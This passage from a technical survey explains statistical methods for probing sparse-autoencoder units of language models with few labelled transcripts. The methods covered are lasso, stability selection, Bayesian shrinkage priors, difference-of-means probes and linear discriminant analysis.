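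The lasso differs from ridge only in penalising the absolute values of the effects instead of their squares. Reducing an effect from 0.01 to 0 lowers the ridge penalty by only 0.0001λ, so a tiny improvement in fit is enough to keep the effect above zero. The same step lowers the lasso penalty by 0.01λ, and the rate of λ per unit stays the same however small the effect is. A feature therefore gets a non-zero effect only if moving away from zero reduces the squared errors faster than λ per unit. When the features are standardised and independent, the lasso shrinks every marginal estimate towards zero by λ/(2n), and sets the estimate to zero if its size is smaller than that.

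Tibshirani also explains the zeros with a picture. For two features, the pairs of effects whose absolute values add to at most some limit form a diamond with its corners on the axes. Pairs that fit the data equally well form an ellipse around the unpenalised estimate. As the ellipse grows, it often first touches the diamond at a corner, where one effect is exactly zero. The region for ridge is a circle, which has no corners.

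In the toy data set, the exact fits are (1 − t, −t, t). Their absolute effects add up to |1 − t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, where it equals 1. The lasso's exact fit is therefore (1, 0, 0), which has only one nonzero effect, while ridge's minimum-norm fit has three.

The elastic net combines the two penalties, with a separate strength for each:

(sum of squared errors) + λ₁ × (sum of absolute effects) + λ₂ × (sum of squared effects)

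With every penalty strength set to 1, the toy data give these results:

| Method | Effects | Non-zero effects | Fitted scores (observed: 1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Elastic net | (0.2, 0, 0.1) | 2 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Ridge | (0.375, −0.125, 0.25) | 3 | 0.625 and 0.125 |

The elastic net is useful when features overlap. If two features are identical and their effects must add up to 0.6, the lasso penalty is 0.6λ however the total is split, as long as neither effect is negative. These splits are equally good under the lasso criterion, so the software may give the whole effect to either feature. The elastic net's squared term restores ridge's equal split, which keeps both features, and the elastic net can still drop irrelevant ones.

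The lasso shrinks large effects less than ridge does. In the earlier example with 5,000 independent features and 100 transcripts, ridge reduced an effect of 0.5 to about 0.005. A lasso threshold of 0.4 would reduce the same effect to about 0.1 and remove nearly all the estimates that are due to chance. Researchers often refit the selected features with a weaker penalty, which removes much of the shrinkage but brings back the winner's curse.

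Like ridge, the lasso corresponds to a prior. Tibshirani shows that its solution is the most probable set of effects when the prior is a double-exponential distribution, which puts more probability than a normal distribution both close to zero and far from it. His simulations, which used eight features, 20 examples and penalties set by cross-validation, match this description. When one feature had a large effect and the rest had none, the lasso's median error was 0.89 and ridge's was 3.53. When all eight had the same modest effect, the errors were 5.30 for the lasso and 2.30 for ridge.

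### Sparse probes that rank features first

Many probes on SAE units use a simpler method with two steps:

1. For each unit, compute the average activity on the positive examples and on the negative examples. Rank the units by the size of the difference and keep the top k.
2. Fit a logistic probe with a penalty on those k units.

Tyagi and Heimersheim keep 1,024 units and use the lasso penalty in the second step, which can drop more of them. This penalty matters when there are few labels, because 1,024 units are usually still enough to fit any labelling of 100 transcripts. The ranking also uses labels, so a researcher who ranks the units before setting test transcripts aside will overestimate the probe's accuracy.

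The ranking depends on the scale of each unit. Suppose a unit averages 10 on the positive examples and 9 on the negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5. Another unit averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first difference is larger (1 compared with 0.4), but it is a fifth of a standard deviation, while the second is two. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that their ranking can favour the less informative unit. They kept it because Kantamneni and colleagues had found that normalising the activities helped only when k was below 32.

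The ranking scores each unit separately, so it can list ten near-copies of the same unit and miss a unit that is informative only in combination with another.

Before sparse probing was used on SAEs, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to neurons, the individual units in a language model's own layers. They probed seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a passage was in French or was Python code. In the main comparison of ranking methods, their probes used between one and eight neurons. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positive examples that the probe flags.

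| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Size of lasso coefficient | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The simple ranking did almost as well as the slow methods. But Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer, or 50 for the search, so the slow methods could not find neurons that the simple ranking had missed. The data sets were also large, with at least 1,400 text sequences each.

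Some properties required many neurons. For true and false factual statements, accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 per cent on the best layer. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled single neurons that predicted facts about people, the model's answers hardly changed. A neuron selected by a probe may therefore carry information that the model also holds elsewhere.

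### From selected units to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that uses the lasso to generate testable hypotheses from labelled texts. It starts from embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent whole texts, and trains an SAE on them without labels. It then fits a lasso that predicts the target from the SAE units. To get a list of 20 hypotheses, the program searches for the penalty λ that leaves exactly 20 non-zero coefficients. The user therefore chooses the length of the list, which doesn't depend on how many units matter.

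A language model then compares texts on which a selected unit is strongly active with texts on which it is weakly active, and proposes a description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power this step can lose. Suppose the average target, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by 0.3 between texts that activate the unit and texts that don't. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the texts that activate the unit match the description, and 90 per cent of the texts that match the description activate the unit. If few texts activate the unit and few match the description, the average target must differ by at least about 0.2 between texts that match and texts that don't. If both percentages are 70 instead of 90, the theorem doesn't guarantee any difference.

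On held-out data, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches were statistically significant, while none of the three other methods had more than 24. The training sets ranged from 8,800 to 200,000 labelled items, so these results show little about what the method would find with only 100 labelled items.

Any statistical model can replace the lasso in the selection step. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses one that adjusts for variables the researcher names in advance. For example, if long conversations contain more false agreement, the researcher could adjust for length so that units that only track length are less likely to be selected.

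### How many labels it takes to find the right features

Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, worked out when the lasso selects exactly the features that truly have effects. Let s be the number of features with non-zero effects. If the features are independent and normally distributed and the effects are strong enough, the lasso needs roughly

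n > 2s × log(p − s)

examples, where log is the natural logarithm. Above this threshold, some λ gives exactly the right set of features, with the right signs, with a probability that approaches 1 as the problem grows. Below it, the probability approaches 0 for every λ.

With 16,384 SAE units, recovering ten true effects requires about 194 examples, and recovering 200 requires about 3,900. The number of units matters much less, since doubling it to 32,768 raises the requirement for ten effects only to 208. A researcher with 100 transcripts could hope to recover about five effects.

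The lasso could reliably separate ten true effects from noise only if the ten features together explained most of the variance in the behaviour. With 194 examples, the largest of about 16,000 marginal estimates for irrelevant features would reach roughly a third of the noise standard deviation by chance. Ten true effects of that size would already explain about half the variance, and the lasso would need them to be larger still.

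When features are correlated, the lasso needs a further condition to select the right ones. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) requires that, when any irrelevant feature is predicted from the features that do have effects, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1 by a fixed margin. In the toy data, the third feature is the sum of the other two, so its total is 2. If the true effects were (1, 1, 0), both scores would be 1, and (0, 0, 1) would fit them just as well with half the penalty. The lasso would then select the irrelevant feature and drop both true ones, even with more transcripts that had the same pattern.

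SAEs can easily contain such units. A concept with one unit in a small SAE often splits into several narrower units in a larger one, and an SAE can contain both broad and narrow units. For example, one unit might be active for any kind of flattery, another for flattery of the user's writing, and a third for flattery of the user's judgement. The lasso may select the broad unit when the two narrow ones have the effects.

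### Lists that change with the sample

In the toy data, a small change in one score can change which features the lasso selects. If the second score is 0.1 instead of 0, the lasso's exact fit is (0.9, 0, 0.1), which uses the first and third features. If the score is −0.1, the fit is (1, −0.1, 0), which uses the first and second. The minimum-norm fit uses all three features in both cases, and each effect differs by less than 0.14 between the two cases.

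Near-copies cause the same problem in larger data sets. Suppose one unit has an effect of 0.5 on a score with variance 1, and a second unit has no effect but has a correlation of 0.95 with the first. In nearly one in five samples of 100 transcripts, the second unit will have the larger marginal estimate. If the first unit's effect is 0.2, this happens in more than one in three.

Tibshirani tested how often the lasso found the right set in a simulation with eight features, three of which had effects. It selected all three 95.5 per cent of the time, but exactly those three only 2.5 per cent of the time, because it often included features with no effect. Best-subset selection found the exact set more often, in 24 per cent of cases, but missed at least one of the three in nearly half.

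Even when a short list of features predicts well, its accuracy alone can't show that a behaviour depends only on those features. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a lasso to choose about ten coordinates from the hidden states of all layers, then refitted the probe on them with a ridge penalty. The probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well. Random sets of the same number of coordinates did worse but still carried some of the information.

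The selected features depend on the SAE as well as on the transcripts. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained with different random seeds or settings often learn different sets of features. A researcher who repeats the study with another SAE may therefore not have the same features to select from.

### Stability selection and its price

In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) use the instability to filter features. The researcher draws a random half of the transcripts, runs the lasso on it and records the selected features. She repeats this about 100 times and keeps the features whose selection rate exceeds a cut-off, usually set between 60 and 90 per cent.

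Under two assumptions, Meinshausen and Bühlmann bound the expected number of irrelevant features that pass the filter:

expected false selections ≤ q² / [(2π − 1) × p]

Here q is the average number of features selected per run and π is the cut-off. With 16,384 units, 20 selections per run and a cut-off of 60 per cent, the bound is about 0.12 false selections. A method called knockoffs instead controls the expected proportion of selections that are false.

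Stability selection was tested on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes and of vitamin production. All but six genes were shuffled across the samples, so only those six could have a real association with production. An ordinary lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly from the rest. All six stood out when each lasso run also varied the penalty on each gene at random, which makes it harder for an irrelevant gene to replace a correlated true one every time. This was a fairly easy test, since the six came from the 200 genes with the strongest marginal associations with production.

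The bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected. Near-copies of a true feature violate the second assumption, because the lasso selects them far more often than unrelated features. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove both assumptions by splitting the data into pairs of non-overlapping halves. But their bound covers only features that the lasso rarely selects, so it may not cover near-copies.

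Near-copies can also hide a real signal. If two of them share an effect and the lasso selects each in half the runs, neither reaches a cut-off of 60 per cent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that one can instead count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group. For an SAE, the researcher could group units with similar directions before looking at the labels. She would then learn that some unit in the group predicts the behaviour, but not which one.

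The main drawback of stability selection is that it misses small effects. Each run uses half the labels, so a dataset of 100 transcripts leaves 50 per run. By Wainwright's formula, this reduces the number of effects the lasso can recover from about five to two or three. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem guarantees that the method will select only those effects above a minimum size, which grows with the penalty and the number of true effects.

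In the earlier example, 5,000 features with effects of about 0.01 together explained half the variance. The lasso would select hardly any feature consistently, so the final list would usually be empty or nearly empty.

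## Priors that learn the sizes of the effects from the data

A researcher who studies a new behaviour usually doesn't know whether it depends on many small effects, which suit ridge regression, or on a few large ones, which suit the lasso. *Polygenic Modeling with Bayesian Sparse Linear Mixed Models* (Zhou, Carbonetto and Stephens, 2012) describes the same difficulty in genetics, where the two standard methods make almost opposite assumptions about DNA variants. It recommends a prior that covers both cases, with a few parameters that describe how many effects are large and how large they are. The researcher estimates these parameters from the same data as the effects.

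### Spike-and-slab priors

A spike-and-slab prior assumes that each feature has a nonzero effect with probability π. Nonzero effects are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation c (the slab), and the rest are exactly zero (the spike). With π = 1, it becomes the normal prior behind ridge. The main output is each feature's posterior inclusion probability, the probability that its effect is nonzero given the labels.

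Suppose a researcher has 100 transcripts, a behaviour score with variance 1 and 16,384 independent, standardised SAE units. She expects 20 units to have non-zero effects and to together explain half the score's variance. Then π is 20/16,384, or about 0.0012, and c² is 0.5/20 = 0.025, so a typical non-zero effect has a size of about 0.16. One unit has a marginal estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. She can calculate its inclusion probability in three steps.

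1. The prior odds that the unit has an effect are 20 to 16,364, or 0.0012.
2. If the unit has no effect, its estimate has variance 0.01. If it has one, the variance is 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035. An estimate of 0.5 is about 4,030 times as probable in the second case.
3. The posterior odds are 0.0012 × 4,030, or about 4.9, which is a probability of 83 per cent.

If the unit has an effect, the best estimate of it is 0.5 × 0.025/0.035 = 0.36. Multiplying by the inclusion probability gives 0.30. For a unit with a marginal estimate of 0.4, the inclusion probability is 17 per cent and the final estimate is 0.05. Ridge would keep the same small fraction of both estimates, but this prior keeps 59 per cent of the first and 12 per cent of the second.

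With correlated features, the calculation has to compare 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible sets of features. Software therefore moves at random from set to set by adding, removing or swapping features, and visits each set in proportion to its posterior probability. A feature's inclusion probability is the share of visited sets that contain it. If two features are near-copies, the visited sets tend to contain one or the other, so each may have an inclusion probability near 50 per cent even when it is almost certain that one of them matters. As with stability selection, the researcher can count how often at least one member of a group of near-copies appears.

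### The horseshoe

The horseshoe prior, which Carvalho, Polson and Scott proposed in 2009, replaces the choice between zero and non-zero with a continuous scale. The effect of feature j is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τωⱼ, where all features share the global scale τ and each has its own local scale ωⱼ. Ridge's prior is the special case in which every local scale is 1. The horseshoe draws the local scales from a half-Cauchy distribution, which has a very long tail. Half of its draws are below 1, but about one in 160 is above 100 and one in 1,600 is above 1,000. A small τ pulls all the effects towards zero, but the few features with huge local scales can still have large effects.

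For independent, standardised features, the fraction of an unpenalised estimate that survives is

nτ²ωⱼ² / (σ² + nτ²ωⱼ²)

where σ² is the noise variance. Most of these fractions are close to 0 or 1. When τ = σ/√n, a plot of their distribution has a peak at each end and looks like a horseshoe.

The researcher still has to choose τ or give it a prior of its own. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, show how to derive it from a guess at the number of features that matter. They add up the surviving fractions and call the sum the effective number of non-zero coefficients. Before any labels arrive, the expected fraction for each feature is a/(1 + a), where a = τ√n/σ. Setting p × a/(1 + a) equal to the guess p₀ and solving for τ gives

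τ₀ = p₀/(p − p₀) × σ/√n

With 20 expected effects, 16,384 units, 100 transcripts and σ = 1, τ₀ is 20/16,364 × 1/10, or about 0.00012. A unit then needs a local scale of about 800 to keep half of its estimate. For yes-or-no labels, Piironen and Vehtari replace σ² by 1/(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the proportion of positive labels. If half the labels are positive, σ is 2 and τ₀ doubles to 0.00024.

An older default gives τ a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1. At τ = 1, the formula predicts that about 14,900 of the 16,384 units will escape shrinkage, which is close to having no prior at all. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) points out that the derivation of the formula for τ₀ assumes a linear model with uncorrelated, standardised predictors and a horseshoe prior on every coefficient. SAE units with near-copies are correlated,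 so τ₀ is a rough starting value.

The original horseshoe hardly shrinks large effects, which is useful when the data determine them well. But when the two classes are perfectly separable, the data put no upper limit on the coefficients, and their posterior means may not exist. Piironen and Vehtari's regularised horseshoe adds a limit by changing the variance of each effect from τ²ωⱼ² to

c²τ²ωⱼ² / (c² + τ²ωⱼ²)

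This is close to the original variance when τωⱼ is much smaller than c, and close to c² when τωⱼ is much larger. With c = 1 and τ = 0.00012, a local scale of 1,000 gives a standard deviation of 0.12, as before, but a local scale of 100,000 gives about 1 instead of 12. If the researcher has no good idea how large the effects can be, Piironen and Vehtari advise giving c a prior instead of fixing it.

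### A few large effects on a background of small ones

Both of these priors treat most features as irrelevant or nearly so. Zhou and colleagues' Bayesian sparse linear mixed model (BSLMM) gives every feature a small effect from one normal distribution, and a proportion π of features an additional, larger effect from another. It has three main unknowns:

- the share of the variance that all the features explain together
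- the proportion ρ of that share that comes from the larger effects
- π itself

The model is ridge regression if ρ is 0 and a spike-and-slab model if ρ is 1. Zhou and colleagues use uniform priors between 0 and 1 for the explained share and ρ. Their prior for π is uniform on a logarithmic scale, from one feature to all of them. A uniform prior on π itself would give a 90 per cent probability that more than a tenth of the features have large effects.

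They code yes-or-no labels as 0 and 1. They also tried a version designed for such labels, but it was much slower and predicted slightly worse in their tests on mice.

Stephens's adaptive shrinkage, or ash (2016), allows more than two typical sizes of effect. It takes raw estimates and their standard errors, and assumes that the true effects come from a mixture of a spike at zero and several normal distributions centred on zero. The standard deviations of these distributions are fixed in advance on a grid from very small to very large, so only the mixture weights are unknown. Ash finds the weights that make the observed estimates most probable, then shrinks each estimate using the fitted mixture as the prior. This is empirical Bayes, which Efron and Morris used to explain the James–Stein multiplier, but ash estimates a whole distribution instead of one variance.

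Basic ash treats the estimates as independent, so ten near-copies of one unit count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Its regression version, mr.ash, puts the same mixture prior on the coefficients of a joint model. It updates each coefficient in turn while holding the others fixed, re-estimates the mixture weights, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

### Tests with known effects

Zhou and colleagues compared ridge, a spike-and-slab model and BSLMM on traits simulated from the real DNA of 3,925 people at about 300,000 variants. They gave effects to 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the variants. In other runs they added 10 or 100 moderate effects to 10,000 small ones.

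Ridge predicted the trait clearly less accurately than the other two methods, except when 10,000 variants had effects of the same kind. BSLMM matched the spike-and-slab model when up to 1,000 variants had effects and beat it when there were many small effects. The ranking was different for estimating the explained share. The spike-and-slab model was the most accurate with 10 or 100 effects but badly underestimated the share when there were more. Ridge's estimates were approximately unbiased throughout, though they varied a lot when there were few effects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the explained share depends only on the average size of the effects, while prediction requires good estimates of individual effects.

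Their data on real mice are closer in size to a probing study, with about 10,000 markers and 1,000 animals, half of them used for training. BSLMM predicted two strongly heritable traits better than ridge or a Bayesian version of the lasso. For body mass index, which was only weakly heritable, all the methods did equally badly.

Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2025), in *BaGGLS*, simulated 500 data sets, each with 500 examples, yes-or-no labels and 56 coefficients, three of them nonzero. The average distance between the estimated and true coefficients was 1.38 with the lasso penalty, 0.81 with the horseshoe and 0.70 with their own method, which also shrinks groups of related coefficients together. The lasso used an untuned default penalty, which may explain part of its larger error. The simulations also had almost nine examples per coefficient, whereas a probe on SAE units may have more than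 a hundred coefficients per example.

*LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026) reports a harder test with fewer examples. It used 1,000 simulated, correlated features, 20 of which had an effect of 1. With 100 examples, a spike-and-slab model's absolute errors totalled 29.8, more than the 20 that would result from setting every effect to zero. The model's F1 score for finding the right features was 0.325. By Wainwright's formula, the lasso needs about 275 examples for 20 effects among 1,000 independent features, so a better prior did not remove the need for labels.

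*On the Hyperprior Choice for the Global Shrinkage Parameter* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2016) compared the horseshoe with a cross-validated lasso on real data. Four of the data sets recorded gene activity in cancer studies, with 54 to 102 samples and 1,536 to 7,129 measurements per sample. With any reasonable guess at the number of relevant genes, the horseshoe gave better predicted probabilities than the lasso, though the two differed less in classification accuracy. With the global scale set to 1, the horseshoe did worse than the lasso on two of the four data sets.

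### Sensitivity to the prior when labels are few

The argument for these methods depends on the data being able to correct a poor initial guess. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5,000 independent features explain half the variance, and that either all of them have effects of about 0.01 or only 50 do, of about 0.1 each. With 100 transcripts, about 14 of the 5,000 marginal estimates would exceed 0.3 in size in the first case and about 15 in the second. The count varies by about four from sample to sample, so the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. With 10,000 transcripts, about two estimates would exceed 0.05 in size in the first case and about 31 in the second.

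Piironen and Vehtari found the same problem in their ovarian cancer data, which have 54 samples and 1,536 measurements. When they gave the global scale the older default prior, its posterior was almost identical to the prior. Many coefficients were in the hundreds, which is implausible for a logistic model. The coefficients were much more sensible when they based the prior on a guess that three genes were relevant. Piironen and Vehtari suspect that redundant measurements partly caused the problem. One apparently relevant gene had a correlation of at least 0.5 with 314 others.

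Researchers can check how much their results depend on the prior by repeating the analysis with different expected numbers of effects. The table shows this check for the 16,384 SAE units in the earlier example. Each row assumes that the units together explain half the variance, so expecting more effects means expecting smaller ones.

| Expected number of effects | Typical size | Inclusion probability, estimate 0.4 | Final effect, estimate 0.4 | Inclusion probability, estimate 0.5 | Final effect, estimate 0.5 |
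|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.019 | 80% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 17% | 0.047 | 83% | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.004 | 12% | 0.012 |
| 16,384 (ridge) | 0.006 | 100% | 0.001 | 100% | 0.002 |

The final effect for an estimate of 0.4 varies about fortyfold across the rows, and the data do little to help choose between them, because about one of 16,384 irrelevant units would reach 0.4 by chance. An estimate of 0.5 would be very unlikely under the last two rows, so a method that learns the prior would move towards the first two, which roughly agree. With 100 labels, a researcher using these priors can therefore recognise one or two very large effects, but any conclusion about whether the rest of the behaviour comes from 200 units or from all of them depends on what the researcher assumed.

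A global scale fixed at its single most probable value can collapse to zero, as the effect variance did in the toy data set with two transcripts. Piironen and Vehtari therefore prefer to average over all plausible values, which avoids the collapse. With few labels, however, the average still depends on the prior for the scale.

Even a correct guess of the number of real effects can increase the error. Piironen and Vehtari simulated 400 separate estimates, each with a standard error of 1, gave 20 of them a true effect of the same size, and set the horseshoe's expected number of effects to 20. This clearly reduced the error when the effects were 6 but increased it when they were 4, because some irrelevant estimates were just as large by chance and counted toward the expected 20.

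### Information from outside the labels

If the labels can't determine the prior, the researcher can look for information elsewhere. SAE units often come with short descriptions, and a language model could rate how relevant each description is to the behaviour. Skinner and colleagues' LLM Sparsity Prior turns such ratings into prior inclusion probabilities. The language model rates each feature from 1 to 5 without seeing the data, and a feature with rating w gets the prior probability

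s × w^η / (average of w^η over all features)

Here s is the average inclusion probability, and η controls how much the ratings count. If η is 0, the ratings have no influence. Skinner and colleagues give η = 0 a prior probability of one half, so that the model can ignore ratings that conflict with the data.

Suppose a language model rates 100 of the 16,384 units 5 and the rest 1. With 20 expected effects and η = 3, the prior probability is about 1 in 12 for units rated 5 and 1 in 1,400 for units rated 1. Without ratings, a unit with a marginal estimate of 0.4 had an inclusion probability of 17 per cent. With ratings, this rises to 94 per cent if the unit was rated 5 and falls to 10 per cent if it was rated 1.

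Skinner and colleagues first tested the method with artificial ratings of controlled quality, in the simulation with 1,000 features. Random ratings left the error within 0.1 of the ordinary spike-and-slab result. At a quality of 0.9, where ratings are off by an average of 0.4 points, the error fell to about a quarter of that result. This quality is a demanding standard, because about 14 of the 20 relevant features would have the top rating, compared with about five of the 980 irrelevant ones. LLM-Lasso, an earlier method, uses ratings to adjust each feature's lasso penalty. With mediocre ratings, its error was up to 1.64 times that of the ordinary lasso.

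They then used ratings by GPT-5.2 to predict kidney injury after heart surgery in five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with just over 1,000 features. The ratings reduced the squared prediction error of the spike-and-slab model in all five groups, by 5 per cent on average. When the language model estimated the inclusion probabilities directly, the error rose in every group. The wording of the prompt mattered little, since 24 of 25 sets of ratings from five prompts improved on the model without ratings for elderly patients.

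In the same study, however, the spike-and-slab lasso, which uses double-exponential distributions for both the spike and the slab, had a lower error without ratings than the spike-and-slab model had with them in four of the five groups. Skinner and colleagues also report that ratings helped more when there were fewer patients. But for the spike-and-slab model, the gain from ratings was 0.27 with 100 patients and 0.19 with 200, with standard errors of 0.13 and 0.07, so the difference could easily be chance.

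The step from patients to SAE units is large. A language model can draw on extensive medical writing about the causes of kidney injury, but there is no comparable literature on the units of a new SAE, and their descriptions can be wrong. The ratings also favour units that sound relevant, so a unit that predicts false agreement for an unexpected reason would need stronger evidence than it would without the ratings.

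The prior could also come from related behaviours. Software can label some behaviours automatically, such as agreement with a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. With 10,000 transcripts labelled this way, the researcher could estimate how many units have effects and how large the effects are, and use these estimates as the prior for a behaviour with only 100 labels. She could also favour the same units, but that is riskier because two behaviours may have similar numbers of effects in different units.

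Geneticists already analyse related traits together. *ML-MAGES enables multivariate genetic association analyses with genes and effect size shrinkage* (2025) groups variants by whether they affect one trait or several. It also trains neural networks on simulated data with known effects to learn how far to shrink each estimate. These networks were more accurate than the elastic net on new simulations. But the real data came from more than 330,000 people, so the study doesn't show whether borrowing information from a related trait would help with 100 people.

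### Exact sampling and faster approximations

Spike-and-slab and horseshoe models have no simple formula for the posterior. The standard solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long series of samples whose distribution approaches the exact posterior. Variational inference is faster and approximates the posterior with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions. Its most common form, mean-field, treats the uncertainty in each coefficient as independent of the others, so it can't represent the conclusion that exactly one of two nearly identical features has an effect.

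*To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compares these methods for a regularised horseshoe with 100 training examples and 20 to 1,000 features. In the simulations, the mean-field method ran 7 to 30 times faster than MCMC, and its squared prediction error was 3 to 90 per cent higher. It shrank irrelevant effects closer to zero but often had larger errors on the real ones. The Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the peak of the posterior, failed the quality checks whenever there were at least as many features as examples. On real data, the mean-field method was sometimes 100 to 400 times faster than MCMC and predicted as well or better, but in other cases its error was more than 100 times larger.

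With only 100 transcripts, the researcher may not need an approximation. Piironen and Vehtari ran MCMC for the horseshoe on 7,129 features and 72 samples. Zhou and colleagues' sampler for BSLMM decomposes an n-by-n matrix once, and the computation for each later step grows only in proportion to n. In 2012 it could handle 10,000 people and 500,000 variants on a desktop computer. Zhou and colleagues also found that a shortcut, fixing the variance of the small effects in advance, made predictions worse.

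A greater danger with thousands of overlapping features is that the sampler misses some of the good explanations. If two features are nearly identical, it may settle on one and rarely switch to the other, which would put the first feature's inclusion probability near 100 per cent and the second's near zero. Running several chains from different starting points can reveal this, because some will probably settle on the other feature.

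## Estimating fewer quantities with mean differences and unlabelled data

With 100 labels and thousands of features, a researcher's conclusions about individual effects depend heavily on her prior. She can instead use the labels to estimate a single direction in feature space, or the coefficients of a few fixed combinations of features. Fitting such a probe may also require knowing how much the features vary and which of them rise and fall together, but she can estimate this from unlabelled transcripts, which a model can easily produce by the thousand. She may then learn whether the model's internal state predicts the behaviour, but little about which features are responsible.

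### The direction between two averages

The difference-of-means probe averages the activations of the positive examples (μ₁) and of the negative examples (μ₀), and uses the difference μ₁ − μ₀ as its coefficients. It has no penalty to choose and requires no matrix inversion. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) turns the probe's scores into probabilities by keeping this direction and fitting only an intercept with logistic regression.

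Studies of such probes usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Three positives and four negatives make 12 pairs, and a probe that ranks 9 of the 12 correctly has an AUC of 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a transcript or on how common the behaviour is. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, class means one standard deviation apart give an AUC of 0.76, and means three standard deviations apart give 0.98.

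Ridge regression approaches the same direction as its penalty grows. Code the labels as 0 and 1, and subtract the mean from the labels and from every feature. When λ is much larger than all the d² values, the ridge estimates (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy are close to Xᵀy/λ. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the centred label is n₀/n for a positive and −n₁/n for a negative, so

Xᵀy = n₁(n₀/n)μ₁ − n₀(n₁/n)μ₀ = (n₁n₀/n)(μ₁ − μ₀)

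A larger penalty therefore shortens the coefficient vector and turns it towards the mean difference. The direction of a logistic probe with an unpenalised intercept also approaches the mean difference as the penalty grows. In the toy data set, treating the scores 1 and 0 as labels gives a mean difference of (1, −1, 0). The earlier ridge estimates turned towards (1, 0, 1) instead because that model had no intercept and used uncentred data.

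The mean difference still contains one estimate per feature, and the errors add up. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the true class averages are 3 apart. With 50 labels per class, each coordinate of the estimated difference has an error variance of 0.04. If there are 4,096 independent features, the squared errors total about 164, while the squared length of the true difference is 9. The AUC is then about 0.69, compared with 0.98 if the true difference were known. If the transcripts varied equally along only 100 directions, the squared errors would total 4 and the AUC would be about 0.96. The probe therefore works with few labels only if the effective number of features is far below the number of coordinates.

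Supporters also expect the mean difference to work better than a fitted probe when the data changes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites such a finding by Marks and Tegmark. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested four models on medical questions, and the mean difference and a logistic probe had similar AUCs in most writing styles. In one style, the mean difference had a higher AUC in all four models, by 0.070 on average.

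### Linear discriminant analysis

The mean difference ignores correlations between features. Suppose the first of two features averages 1 higher in positive transcripts than in negative ones, and the second has the same average in both classes. Within each class, both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Using the mean difference, (1, 0), as the coefficients gives an AUC of 0.76. The coefficients (1, −0.9) give 0.95, because the second feature is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting it removes most of that noise.

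Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds these coefficients with the formula

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how each pair of features varies together among examples of the same class. If both classes are normally distributed with this covariance, no other score has a higher AUC. For 4,096 features, however, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A hundred labelled transcripts leave most directions with no observed variation at all, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

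The usual remedy is to shrink the estimate S towards a simple matrix in which all features have the same variance v and no correlations:

(1 − γ)S + γvI

At γ = 1 the probe is the mean difference. Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 formula for γ divides an estimate of the sampling error in S by the squared distance between S and vI, so γ falls as the number of examples grows. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses this estimator in a probe that distinguishes human-written from machine-written text. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) shrinks only the correlations between features and leaves their variances unchanged.

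If the means and covariance come from the same labelled transcripts, LDA adds nothing to ridge regression except another way to choose the penalty. The covariance of all labelled transcripts equals the within-class covariance plus a term that depends only on the mean difference. That term changes the length of the coefficient vector but not its direction, so for every γ above zero, some ridge penalty gives the same direction.

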